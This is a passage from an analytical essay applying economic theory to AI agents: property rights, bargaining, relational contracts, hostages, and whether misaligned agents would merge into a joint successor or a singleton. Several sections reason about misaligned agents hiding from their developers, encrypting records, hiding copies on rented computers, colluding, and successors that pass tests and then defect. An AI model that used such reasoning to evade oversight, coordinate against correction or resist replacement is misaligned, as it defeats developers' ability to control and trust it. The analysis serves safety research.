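An example with invented figures shows why. The mine's manager can treat the coal at a cost of 30 in effort, which adds 50 to the two businesses' joint earnings, or 20 if the mine sells to someone else. The factory's manager can redesign the furnaces at a cost of 40, which adds 70 if both managers cooperate, or 20 if the factory has the mine but not its manager's help. Each improvement depends on the know-how of the manager who made it. In bargaining, each manager receives what their improvement would have earned without the other manager, plus half of the remaining gain.

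| | Mine manager's return (cost 30) | Factory manager's return (cost 40) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate owners | 20 + 15 = **35** | 0 + 35 = 35 | 20 |
| Factory owns both | 0 + 25 = 25 | 20 + 25 = **45** | 30 |

Under separate ownership, only the coal treatment goes ahead. If the factory buys the mine, the mine's manager no longer has coal to sell elsewhere and stops treating it, but the furnace redesign becomes worthwhile. The factory should buy the mine because the redesign is worth more than the treatment. If the treatment were worth more, the two should stay separate. Neither arrangement produces both improvements, which together would have been worth 50.

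In this theory, haggling continues inside the merged firm, whereas Williamson sees common ownership mainly as a way to reduce it. The takeover protects one party's investment by exposing the other's, so integration has a drawback even without tired managers or bureaucracy. The theory applies directly to AI agents under common command, since they keep their separate goals and still have to decide how hard to work for somebody else's benefit. It would not apply inside a successor that really had a single goal.

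Hart and John Moore extended the theory in 1990. According to *The Nobel Prize* (2025), a biographical account of Hart, their model emphasized the difference between human and non-human assets. A company can own a furnace but not the skill of the person who runs it, who can always leave. A firm with few non-human assets may therefore be rather flimsy, since its owner controls little that the staff need.

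An AI agent's skill works like human know-how, but it is stored in weights and memory files that someone else can own, copy or switch off. Whoever controls those files controls the skill itself, which no employer of people has ever been able to do. An agent with no legal right to property cannot own anything in the usual sense, so residual control depends on who holds the passwords and encryption keys and who can cut off the power.

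### A headquarters and two managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use property-rights theory to ask whether AI will concentrate control. Their model has three parties: a headquarters, H, and two local managers, M1 and M2. H could be the head office of a café chain, with each manager running one café. The parties first choose who owns the cafés' equipment. Then each makes investments that no contract can specify, such as a manager's effort to learn what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Finally, they produce output and divide the proceeds.

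They divide it by the *Shapley value*, a rule that pays each party the average of what it would add if the parties joined one at a time, in every possible order. Three parties can arrive in six orders. The managers can only work together through headquarters, so in the three orders where M1 arrives before H, M1 adds just what it can produce alone. In one order M1 arrives after H but before M2. In the remaining two it arrives last. M1 therefore keeps investing until the cost of a little more investment equals

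1/3 of its extra return with everyone + 1/6 of its extra return with H only + 1/2 of its extra return alone.

For headquarters, the weights are 1/3 on the return with everyone, 1/6 on the return with each manager separately, and 1/3 on the return when it is alone.

Ownership changes the returns that one or two of the three parties can earn without the rest, because it determines what equipment they would have if the others left. Two numbers describe these returns. The coordination multiplier λ (lambda) is the return on a manager's investment when the manager works with a headquarters that directs both cafés' equipment, divided by the return when headquarters directs only one café's. The autonomy parameter α (alpha) is the share of the one-café return that the manager could get without headquarters.

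Suppose a little more investment by M1 returns 60 with headquarters and one café, and α is 0.5. If M1 owns its café, the part of its return that depends on ownership is 25, made up of 60/6 = 10 from working with headquarters and 30/2 = 15 from working alone. If headquarters owns both cafés, M1 has nothing to work with alone, but its return with headquarters is λ times larger. M1 then gets 120/6 = 20 if λ = 2 and invests less than it would as an owner, but it gets 180/6 = 30 and invests more if λ = 3.

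In general, central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always invests more when it owns the equipment, so above this threshold all three parties invest more and central ownership is better. Below the threshold, central ownership may still be better if headquarters' investment matters enough. With α = 0.5, the threshold is 2.5. For a manager who can achieve nothing alone, any coordination gain is enough to exceed the threshold.

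### What happens when local knowledge can move

The result reverses if each café is useless without knowledge that only its own manager can hold. Even if headquarters owns both sets of ovens, it and M1 gain nothing from the second café without M2's knowledge, so the multiplier λ drops out. In the numerical example, M1's return is 10 under central ownership and 25 if it owns its café. Headquarters has the same incentive either way, because it cannot profit from the ovens without a manager's knowledge. Local ownership is therefore better, however large the gains from coordination would have been.

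This formalises an argument that the economist Friedrich Hayek made against central planning in 1945. Hayek thought much useful knowledge is local, fleeting or hard to put into words, so the person on the spot should make the decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens that argument. AI systems can digitise old records, learn people's unspoken habits of work from recordings and transcripts, and find patterns in data that no person would have noticed. For example, executives at Walmart's headquarters may now know from sales data which customers are loyal to peppermint ice cream, something a shopkeeper may once have known better than they could.

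If the knowledge can move to headquarters along with the equipment, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. AI can bring this about without making coordination more valuable, by removing the obstacle that kept headquarters from using it. But if headquarters has its own expertise and AI makes that easy to send out, local managers may be able to do without headquarters.

Hayek's side also argued that no single mind could process so much information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent this with *N* managers and a headquarters that can handle only *K* of their assets at once. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better whenever

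λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With ten managers and α = 0.5, a headquarters that can handle all ten assets needs λ above about 1.6. If it can handle only five, λ has to exceed 3.2. AI that reads more documents at once and searches large databases raises *K*, the number of assets headquarters can handle, and so reduces the λ required.

The shift began before modern AI. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a system at headquarters that told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said of the result, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." The case shows decisions moving to the centre once information could get there. It is weaker evidence for the model's account of investment, because it doesn't establish whether managers stopped learning about their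 customers.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why control might stay dispersed. Machines still do badly in rare situations with little data, and people may read a customer's face better. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to act without waiting for instructions from Earth. Agents far from the centre may need residual control rights to handle events that no contract covered. Laws on competition, privacy and professional licensing can keep decisions separate even where combining them would be cheaper, and people may simply want a human judge or pilot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy, but allow that local decision-making may work better in turbulent periods.

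In the model, whether knowledge can move is fixed, but a strategic agent might be able to choose. Sharing its record of past jobs would weaken A's hold over B, so A has reason to encrypt the record or reveal only its conclusions. A would then be in the same position as the café manager whose knowledge cannot leave. If so, AI should centralise control most where the centre can already inspect and copy its agents' files, as a developer usually can with its own models. Independent agents that guard their files would have a better chance of staying independent.

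### Platforms that can refuse a user's agent

AI shopping assistants have already led to a dispute of this kind. A person asks an AI agent to use their account with an online shop, but the shop wants only people to use its accounts. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) treats the power to decide whether the agent may use the account as a residual control right. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's right to authorise an automated agent to do what the account holder could already do by hand. The account holder can revoke this authorisation at any time, and the agent gets no privileges beyond the account holder's own.

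The model has a user, an agent provider and a platform. The user sets up workflows and writes down preferences, the provider adapts its agent to the platform, and the platform maintains its security and infrastructure. All three investments are worth less elsewhere. The parties again divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, so the outcome depends on what each pair could do without the third party. The user and provider can achieve something without the platform if the user has a protected right to delegate, but nothing if the platform has a veto.

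Suppose the user, agent and platform together produce 120, the user and platform alone would produce 60, and the agent and platform alone would produce 30 (for example, through an assistant built into the site). With a platform veto, the formulas give the user 40, the agent provider 25 and the platform 55. If a protected right lets the user and agent produce 48 without the platform's cooperation, the shares become 48, 33 and 39. The user and provider each gain a sixth of that 48, and the platform loses a third. The total is still 120, but the user and provider now earn more from investing, because increasing what they can produce without the platform also strengthens their bargaining position. Zhang and Xu conclude that a veto leads the user and provider to invest less.

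Zhang and Xu also argue that an unconditional right to delegate would leave agents too careless. An agent can leak private data, overload a site or confuse its fraud detection, and the provider receives only a third of the benefit from reducing such risks. But their formal model supports this worry less well than their discussion does, because it uses one variable for both the agent's capability and its safety. In the model, a right to delegate makes the provider invest more, and more investment always reduces risk, so agents become safer. The model would need separate variables to show how a capable agent could be careless, and Zhang and Xu acknowledge that a richer version could have them.

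Their proposed compromise is certification. Platforms could not refuse access to an agent that proves it has the user's authority, keeps audit logs, limits how often it contacts the site and collects little data, but they could still block any other agent. The right balance would vary between services, because a shopping agent mostly reads listings, while an agent inside a messaging app reads messages from people who never agreed to its presence.

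The best-known case is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions on where to go next. In March 2026 Amazon won an order that kept the assistant out of customers' accounts (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). On 4 August a federal appeals court threw out the order, reasoning that the assistant is a tool, so it is the user who gains access to Amazon's computers. On 10 September the court left that ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

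The ruling concerned computer-crime laws and did not create a delegation right. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that it was narrow, and the judges noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Soon afterwards, on 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, and told Muse's users that unauthorised agents violate its conditions of use. Amazon complained that the agent did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, observes that both moves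 relied on contract law instead of hacking law.

Amazon could block Muse without a judge's permission because it runs the servers and controls access to them until someone forces it to stop. A provider that spends heavily on adapting an agent to Amazon's site therefore risks losing that investment, even after the appeals court's ruling. AI agents dealing with one another outside the law would be in a similar position, except that they could not hope for a court to intervene later.

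### Keeping promises for the sake of future trade

People often manage without courts by using *relational contracts*, informal agreements that both sides keep because they value the future relationship. Hadfield and Koh point out that such agreements are common inside firms as well as between them, partly because they are flexible. The parties can fill gaps by relying on shared norms about what is fair instead of listing every situation in advance. It is an open question whether AI agents with unintended goals would share enough norms to do this, but they would not need shared norms to have an incentive to protect a valuable future relationship.

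Suppose A could gain 30 by cheating B once, for instance by taking payment and delivering nothing. Honest trade with B is worth 5 a period to A, over and above what it could earn elsewhere. If A cheats, B never deals with it again. Let δ (delta) be the value A places on a payoff in the next period as a fraction of the same payoff now. The future of the relationship is then worth 5δ + 5δ² + 5δ³ and so on, which adds up to 5δ/(1 − δ). A keeps its word if

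30 ≤ 5 × δ/(1 − δ).

So δ must be at least 30/35, or about 0.86. At 0.85 the future is worth only about 28, so A cheats. In general, the one-time gain from cheating must not exceed δ/(1 − δ) times the value of the relationship per period.

An agent might have a low δ because it is impatient or because it doubts that the relationship will last. If A is perfectly patient, δ is the probability that it will still be there next period, and δ/(1 − δ) is the number of further deals it can expect. Cheating gains A six times as much as one honest deal, so A will stay honest only if it expects at least six more deals. It will cheat if there is more than a one-in-seven chance that its developer will replace it before the next deal.

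An agent that expects to be replaced soon is therefore a bad partner, at least if it cares only about what happens while it is running. The problem gets worse if both the agent, A, and its partner, B, know the date. A has no reason to be honest in the last deal, so B will refuse to rely on it then. A then has nothing to lose by cheating in the deal before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal. B's promises to A also become less reliable, since B has little future business with A to protect.

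But replacement does much to weaken an agent's reason to be honest only if it ends the pursuit of what the agent cares about. The chemistry agent wants compounds, and if its replacement will also pursue compounds and inherit its reputation, the agent has almost as much reason to be honest as if it were staying. Developers who find a misaligned agent will usually try to replace it with one that has different goals, and then the old agent's concern for the future gives it no reason to protect the new one's reputation. Misaligned agents that expect correction would therefore find it hard to trade on trust with one another, and would have less reason to keep their promises to people.

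Agents can partly make up for a short life by trading in smaller pieces. Suppose A delivers once a month and faces a 30 per cent chance of replacement each month. With δ at 0.7, the relationship is worth less than 12 to A, far below the 30 it could steal. If A and B divide each delivery and payment into six instalments, A can steal only 5 at a time. Its chance of surviving until the next instalment is about 94 per cent, and future trade is worth nearly 14 to it, so it keeps its word. Agents could settle accounts every few seconds if messages cost almost nothing, but smaller instalments do not help when the valuable thing cannot be divided, such as a password that gives full control of a data centre.

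If B would notice the theft only half the time, A needs to expect twelve more deals instead of six, which requires a δ of about 0.92. Shared records can increase the penalty by warning other partners. If four partners would all stop dealing with a cheat, A would lose 20 a period instead of 5, and a δ of 0.6 would be enough. But if A can cheat all four at once, the gain from cheating rises to 120, and 0.6 is no longer enough. Records also don't help much if a cheat can start again under a new name. Hadfield and Koh cite a theoretical result by Harry Pei that cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players who can manipulate their records, but can sometimes survive among players with lives of medium length.

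Two programs that can read each other's code can also cooperate without expecting to deal with each other again. If each follows the rule of cooperating only with a program that follows the same rule, neither can gain by cheating. Game theorists have shown that this works for simple programs. Large neural networks are a much harder case, because another agent could have all of a network's weights and still be unable to tell what it will do.

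### Hostages and third parties

When trust isn't enough, A can hand over something it will lose if it cheats. Economists call this a *hostage*, after the practice of rulers exchanging relatives to secure a treaty. At a δ of 0.7, A's future with B was worth about 12 and the temptation was 30, so a hostage worth 19 to A would cover the difference.

A good hostage is valuable to the party that gives it up and worthless to the party that holds it. Otherwise the holder may invent a breach to keep it. Computing time is a poor hostage because nearly every agent can use more of it. A copy of A's weights is worse, since B could run it or search it for weaknesses. Agents with odd goals may have better hostages to offer. The chemistry agent has no interest in maps of stars, so it would gain nothing by keeping the astronomy agent's telescope, while the astronomy agent would badly want it back. The hostage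 has to be something the agent can't copy, like the telescope, because an agent that hands over a file can keep a copy.

Two misaligned agents that hide from their developers might also hold each other hostage, because each knows enough to expose the other. The threat is strong, but carrying it out could lead investigators to the agent that made the report, so an agent that cheats might not believe it.

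A trusted third party can hold the deposit instead. It could also keep records, judge disputes or release payment only on delivery. Hadfield and Koh note that before governments regulated trade, merchants relied on such private arrangements, including clubs that could expel dishonest members. A third party at the centre of a large network has more power than any single trader, because it can cut a cheat off from everyone in the network.

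The intermediary must also have reason not to steal what it holds. If it holds 30 for each pair of traders and earns a fee of 1 per period from each pair, it can expect to lose 1 a period by stealing 30, so it stays honest only if its δ is at least 0.97. That is much stricter than the 0.86 that A needed. A long-established bank might meet this requirement, but it would probably report the business of two agents hiding from their developers. Such agents would need another hidden agent that expects to operate for a long time, or a program that neither of them could alter. The program could release payment when a file matching an agreed fingerprint arrived. Like a judge, it could not verify whether A had been careful with its forecasts.

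## Whether two agents with different goals would build a joint successor

Hostages, deposits and small instalments make trade between agents safer, but their costs continue for as long as the agents trade. In the 2008 post *trade or merge?*, Dai argued that AIs could replace such recurring costs with the one-time cost of merging.

### From two companies to one AI

The argument begins with two companies that could gain by cooperating. If they trade, they face the usual transaction costs and miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs.

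Dai had discussed such a case nine years earlier with the economist Robin Hanson. In the exchange, which Dai (1999) quotes in *Re: Merge Intel & Microsoft*, Hanson said that an agreement between Intel and Microsoft would be hard to monitor, because Intel could secretly give the computer maker Dell a discount, or report one it had never given. If one company owned both businesses, neither would gain by deceiving the other in this way.

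*Merger Failures* (Banal-Estañol and Seldeslachts, 2009) models companies that agree to merge and then put no effort into making the merger work, each counting on the other to do it. Suppose either partner can make the merger succeed by doing work that costs 6, and success is worth 10 to each. A partner gains 4 if it does the work itself and 10 if the other does it. If each leaves the work to the other, the merger goes ahead and fails.

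Dai thought AIs could avoid this problem by building a successor that wants only the agreed compromise. Its goal would be a weighted average of the parents' *utility functions*, rules that score each outcome by how much an agent wants it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, an outcome that scores 50 for one parent and 80 for the other would score 30 + 32 = 62 for the successor. The parents would transfer all their information and physical assets to it. They would need to check only once, during construction, that it would pursue the agreed average, and there would be no agency cost after that.

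If merging pays for any two AIs, it may also pay for their successor and a third. Dai concluded that a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a *singleton*, a single agent in control of everything. (A 2019 post by Dai, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, considers what merging would mean for law and for people's ability to shut AIs down.)

Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can change themselves. A group of them could agree to adopt the same combined utility function. This should work as well as merging, provided that someone, perhaps a trusted third party, can verify and enforce the change. But Dai doubted that the process would continue until all the minds shared one utility function, because when only two groups remain, nobody is left to act as the third party.

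That doubt applies less directly to agents that build a successor, since both can watch the work themselves. They still have to hand over their resources, and neither will want to go first. One solution is to program the successor to act entirely for one agent if the other fails to hand over its share, so that going first carries little risk.

It is harder for A to know whether B has handed over everything to the successor. B could hide a copy of itself on rented computers, and that copy could keep pursuing B's goal while the successor also spends part of the joint resources on it. A third party could search both sides for hidden copies, but if only two agents are left, each has to search the other.

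### When a merger pays for itself

Dai gave no figures, so the test below is an illustration with invented ones. Let *c* be the yearly cost of trading, *a* the yearly agency cost that remains after a merger, and *V* the one-time cost of checking the successor. The discount rate *r* measures how much less the agents value a payoff for each year they have to wait. A merger saves *c* − *a* every year, and the present value of those savings is

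(*c* − *a*)/(1 + *r*) + (*c* − *a*)/(1 + *r*)² + … = (*c* − *a*)/*r*.

The agents should therefore merge if *V* < (*c* − *a*)/*r*. With *c* = 5, *a* = 1 and *r* = 0.1, the limit is 40. The trading cost *c* should include the value of deals that never happen because the agents don't trust each other. The discount rate *r* should reflect any chance that developers will shut down both the agents and their successor. If the agents value next year's payoffs at 70% of this year's, the limit falls to about 9.

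So far the test assumes that the check always works. Suppose instead that there is a 5 per cent chance of a fault that costs the parents 1,000, and that they cannot undo the merger. The expected loss is 50, which is more than the 40 they would save, so merging would leave them worse off even if the check were free. With a free check, merging is worthwhile only if the chance of such a fault is below 4 per cent.

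More checking reduces the risk but costs more:

| Check | Cost | Remaining risk | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 5 | 5% | 55 |
| Thorough | 15 | 1.5% | **30** |
| Exhaustive | 38 | 0.5% | 43 |

Only the thorough check keeps the total below 40. Dai's argument therefore requires checking to be possible and to use few resources, at least when the agents have a lot to lose.

The remaining agency cost *a* may not be close to zero either. A successor with a lot of work to do would probably divide it among many sub-agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that sub-agents see task-specific information and do not automatically share intermediate results. A supervisor can monitor them, but monitoring works well only if the supervisor can verify the results with little effort and the sub-agents have no reason to distort what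 they reveal. Sub-agents with exactly the successor's goal would have little reason to deceive it. If their goals differed enough to raise *a* from 1 to 4, the limit would fall from 40 to 10.

The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the step from two agents to a whole society. Suppose ten agents all trade with one another, and ending any one trading relationship saves 40, split equally between the two sides. Two agents that merge save the full 40 on their trade with each other. They also save 20 on each of the eight other agents, which now deal with one partner instead of two, for a total of 200. A merger saves the merging pair only 60 when three agents remain and 40 when two remain, so if every merger costs 50, merging stops at two agents. This assumes that dealing with a large partner costs no more than dealing with a small one. If trading costs rose with the amount at stake, the last merger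 might be the most valuable.

### Who sets the weights?

Building a successor gives the agents a way to enforce a bargain, but they still have to reach one. They must agree on the weights and also on the units of utility, because utility functions have no natural unit. The chemistry agent would make the same choices whether it scored each compound as 1 or 10, but with the weights fixed, its scores would count ten times as much in the average if it used 10.

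Weights also don't translate directly into shares of resources. Suppose the parents have 100 machines, and each values the machines working for its goal at the square root of their number, so that every extra machine adds a little less. With equal weights, the successor gives each goal 50 machines. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it gives them 69 and 31, and with 0.7 and 0.3, about 84 and 16. If every extra machine were worth as much as the last, the successor would give all the machines to the goal with the higher weight, and if the weights were equal, it would rate every split the same.

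In that case the agents could draw lots and build a successor devoted entirely to the winner's goal. An agent that values every machine equally should be as happy with a 60 per cent chance of all 100 machines as with 60 for certain. The loser would want to back out, so both agents would have to give up control of their resources before the draw.

One proposal is to weight each agent's goals by its strength. The entry on *value handshakes* at LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI, quotes a story by the blogger Scott Alexander in which an AI that wants paperclips meets one from another galaxy that wants thumbtacks. A war would waste resources, and even the winner might be too weak to resist a third party. The two could instead merge into one AI that holds both sets of values, weighted by each side's strength or chance of winning.

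*Gains from trade through compromise* gives an example in which one side wants to preserve wild ecosystems and the other wants to eliminate them because they contain so much suffering. Each has a 50 per cent chance of controlling the first artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and imposing its values. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so the contest is worth 50 to each on average. Both would do better with any compromise that each valued at more than 50, perhaps one that kept the ecosystems but greatly reduced the suffering.

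Relative strength indicates what each agent could expect without a deal, but it does not settle how to divide the gain from making one. It also gives each agent a reason to exaggerate its strength. An agent with a secret advantage might be unable to prove it has one without revealing what it is. An agent could even change its own goal before the negotiation. If the astronomy agent came to regard anything less than 60 machines as worthless, an honest inspection would confirm that it needed 60. To prevent this, the parents could base the weights on each agent's goal from before the talks, but they would need reliable records of those goals.

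Even if the agents cannot agree on weights, they may be able to reduce their losses from a failed negotiation. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, is working on *safe Pareto improvements*, changes that reduce the losses from conflict without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement on what is fair. For example, two agents might agree that if talks fail, they will calculate the likely result of a fight and divide the resources accordingly instead of fighting. The Center warns that AIs might rule out such arrangements by making incompatible commitments too early.

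Trade also requires bargaining, and does so repeatedly. Bargaining therefore counts against a merger only if settling everything at once is harder or riskier than negotiating a series of deals. It might well be, because small deals teach each agent what the other wants and a mistake in one of them does little harm, whereas a mistake in the weights could last as long as the successor does.

### Agents with different beliefs

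The weights raise a further problem if the parents disagree about facts. Dai suggested averaging their beliefs as well as their utility functions. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, showed that such an average can give both parties a worse deal than they could have had.

In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. A robot that averages their beliefs and gives their preferences equal weight will split the cake, which is worth 20 to each. Both would prefer a robot that gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, because each expects to get 0.9 × 30 = 27 from it.

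The economist John Harsanyi proved that when all parties share the same beliefs, a policy that cannot be improved for one party without hurting another maximises a fixed weighted average of their utilities. Critch and Russell showed that when beliefs differ, the weights must change as evidence comes in. The robot multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what happened, then rescales the weights. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice everything now scores 27, compared with 20 for an equal split. If each had been only 60 per cent sure, giving her everything would score 18, so the robot would still split the cake.

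A successor built this way might end up working almost entirely for one parent. Both would have agreed to this because each expected its own predictions to come true. But Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Agents that had just pooled all their information might have few disagreements left, and fixed weights would then do little harm.

### No goal function to average

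Averaging two agents' goals requires a utility function for each, and current AI agents do not have these in usable form. Training produces a neural network with billions of weights but no separate list of goals that another program could read.

Dai saw a related difficulty, that an intelligent agent may have aims that do not amount to maximising anything, such as answering philosophical questions. Dai suggested that the agent might satisfy those aims first and then treat its remaining goals as something to maximise. But an agent that never finished with philosophy would never reach the second stage.

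One reply is that agents may eventually learn to find the parts of their own networks that evaluate outcomes, and average the outputs of those parts. Nobody knows whether such parts would be separate enough from the rest of the network for this to work. Another reply is that competition will favour agents with clearly defined goals, because they can gain by merging. That would happen only if they were nearly as capable as the others and merging gave them a large advantage.

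The parents could also train a successor without writing down a goal. Each would grade the candidate's work, and training would reward the weighted average of their grades. But this is close to the method that made the parents misaligned. They would face the same problem as their developers, and being misaligned would not make them better at solving it.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, by Lee, Kondor and Ngo, represents an agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes instead of giving it explicit goals. It proves that averaging the members' probabilities can never leave every member strictly better off by the paper's measure. Raising each member's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplying them together and rescaling sometimes can, as long as there are at least three possible outcomes. Suppose two agents each give a shared project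 a probability of 90 per cent, their own project 7 per cent and the other's project 3 per cent. Averaging leaves the shared project at 90 per cent, while multiplying with equal weights raises it to almost 91. Multiplying favours what both agents already support, but someone would still have to estimate the probabilities. These describe what an agent tends to bring about, which may differ from what it would want in a new situation.

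Parents that could not combine their goals could still make decisions jointly, for instance by voting or by giving each control over certain matters. They would keep separate goals and have to watch each other, so the agency costs that Dai hoped to remove would return. Ordinary trade requires much less of them, because an agent can accept or refuse an offer without being able to describe its own goal.

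### Is a new system easier to check?

Dai's claim that a new AI is easier to check than an existing one depends on what the parent agents can see. An existing agent can show its partner one program while running another. If both parents watch the successor's construction, they can be fairly sure which program it runs.

The two agents also need to know what the program will do. Having all of a neural network's weights is not enough to predict its behaviour, so in this respect a new network is as hard to check as an old one. It may even be harder, because it has no record of past behaviour.

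Unlike someone inspecting an existing agent, the parents can design the successor to be easy to understand. They might write its goal as a separate, readable component and keep the rest as simple as possible. This could lower its performance. If a readable successor earned 3 less each year than its parents did separately, the yearly saving would fall from 4 to 1, and the most the parents should spend on checking would fall from 40 to 10.

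The two agents can also test the successor in simulated situations before they hand anything over, but a faulty successor might recognise the tests and behave well until they end. A much more capable parent might also introduce a fault deliberately, by hiding a preference for its own goal where the other parent will not find it. The weaker parent could insist on a design simple enough for it to check, or decline to merge. In a trade, it would have to check only the goods or services it was buying.

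### Will the successor keep the compromise?

A successor that starts with the right goal might not keep it. It will probably go on learning and may build successors of its own, and each change could alter what it pursues.

The usual reply, that an agent has good reason to protect its goal, does not show that it can. A successor that wants both compounds and star maps can foresee that a later version that no longer cared about star maps would make fewer of them, so it would try to prevent the change. But whenever it retrains itself or builds a replacement, it has to check that the new version has the intended goal, as its parents had to do with it. This is harder if the weights on the two goals shift with the evidence, because an agreed shift towards one parent's goal can look like drift.

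Even slow drift in the successor's goals could outweigh the savings. If the successor has a 1 per cent chance each year of abandoning the compromise, causing a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 10 a year, and the merger saves only 4. The merger avoids a net loss only if that chance is at most 0.4 per cent a year, before counting the cost of checking. When a trading partner's goals change, the other agent can usually stop dealing with it.

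The parents could keep running and keep the power to correct their successor. They would then have to monitor it, which raises *a*, and agree on when to intervene. They would also hold the residual control rights, so the arrangement would resemble a joint venture more than the complete handover Dai described.

A trial would be another safeguard. Suppose the parents first give the successor a tenth of their resources, so that they lose 100 instead of 1,000 if it is faulty. If the chance of a fault is 5 per cent, the expected loss from the trial is 5. A sound successor is worth 40, which gives an expected gain of 38 before losses. If the trial always reveals a fault, the parents can use up to 33 on checking and still justify merging, which they could not justify at all without the trial. But if half of all faulty successors behave well until they receive the rest of the resources, the expected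 loss rises to 27.5, and the most the parents can use on checking falls to 10.5.

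## What would stop one agent from doing everything by copying itself

An agent that grows by copying itself avoids the hardest parts of a merger. It doesn't have to negotiate how to weight different goals, and nobody has to find and read its goal, because a copy of the network has whatever goal the original had. An agent that could copy itself easily might therefore keep taking on work until it had nobody left to trade with. Economists have long asked what stops a firm from expanding in the same way. Hadfield and Koh quote Frank Knight's 1933 remark that the chance of monopoly profit offers "a powerful incentive to continuous and unlimited expansion of the firm".

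### The puzzle of selective intervention

Coase replied that large organisations are harder to manage, and in 1967 Williamson turned this into a model. Suppose every manager directs ten people, and each layer carries out only 90 per cent of what the layer above intended. With 10,000 workers at the bottom, orders pass down four steps, so about 66 per cent of the work serves the purpose of the person at the top. With 100,000 workers there are five steps, and the share falls to 59 per cent.

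Williamson later saw a gap in this explanation. A firm that buys its supplier could let the supplier's manager carry on as before and overrule him only on the rare occasions when that would raise the total value of the two businesses. Williamson called this policy *selective intervention*. If it worked, the merged businesses would never do worse than they had separately and would occasionally do better, so firms could go on merging until only one was left. Since real economies contain many firms, something must prevent selective intervention from working.

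He answered in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) that neither side can make its promises believable. The owner promises to intervene only when it helps, but the owner also decides what counts as helping, and courts rarely settle disputes between headquarters and divisions. Headquarters also controls the accounts, so it can charge a division for overheads and take back profits it promised to leave there. The manager promises to look after the equipment, but no longer owns it and may skip maintenance to raise this year's bonus. Firms therefore end up paying managers mostly by salary, which gives them weaker incentives than they had as owners.

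Suppose a supplier's owner can make improvements each year that take 20 in effort and bring in 30. After a takeover, the owner stays on as manager, and headquarters promises to pass on all the division's profits but could later deduct 15 of the 30 for overheads. The manager expects this and stops making the improvements, so the two businesses together lose 10 a year. In one year out of ten, headquarters can gain 60 by coordinating them, an average of 6 a year. The takeover would therefore be worth 6 a year if the manager could rely on the promise, but loses 4 a year because he can't.

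### When the staff are copies

Suppose the manager is a copy of the agent at headquarters, and both want as many chemical compounds as possible. The copy makes the improvements because 30 is more than 20, and it doesn't care whose account the money goes into. Headquarters gains nothing by moving profits around. The takeover is therefore worth the full 6 a year, without any promises. Williamson's answer depends on owners and managers wanting different things, so it fails for copies that share a goal. It would still hold for copies with indexical goals, since each would want the resources for itself.

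Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered the related case of whole brain emulations, software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Copies would be easy to make, but they would diverge as they had different experiences. Shulman argued that evolutionary pressures would favour superorganisms, groups of emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could override human values, but could also help solve global coordination problems.

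In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argued that bureaucracy and agency problems limit how much human organisations gain from size, but that the parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own. He added that such a system could keep secrets better because it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire or bribe.

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) extended the argument to a whole economy. In many industries, larger companies have an advantage because of fixed costs or network effects, but coordination costs grow faster than the number of people, so companies eventually stop growing. Dai imagined a company whose workers are all AIs loyal to its chief executive. It would avoid every cost that comes from people wanting different things, including audits, proving one's honesty, and deals that fail because one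 side will not reveal what it knows. Unlike the merger Dai had proposed in 2008, this plan does not require an explicit utility function. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI should not control everything. The savings come from the workers sharing a goal, so copies that shared an unintended goal, rather than loyalty to a person, should save just as much.

Dai also thought that AGI-based groups could grow larger than Shulman's superorganisms. A group of emulations can either give each task to the person best suited to it, and so have members with different values, or use copies of one person, who will be poorly suited to some tasks. Dai expected copies of an AGI to specialise while keeping their common values. Much of the argument depends on this assumption about training.

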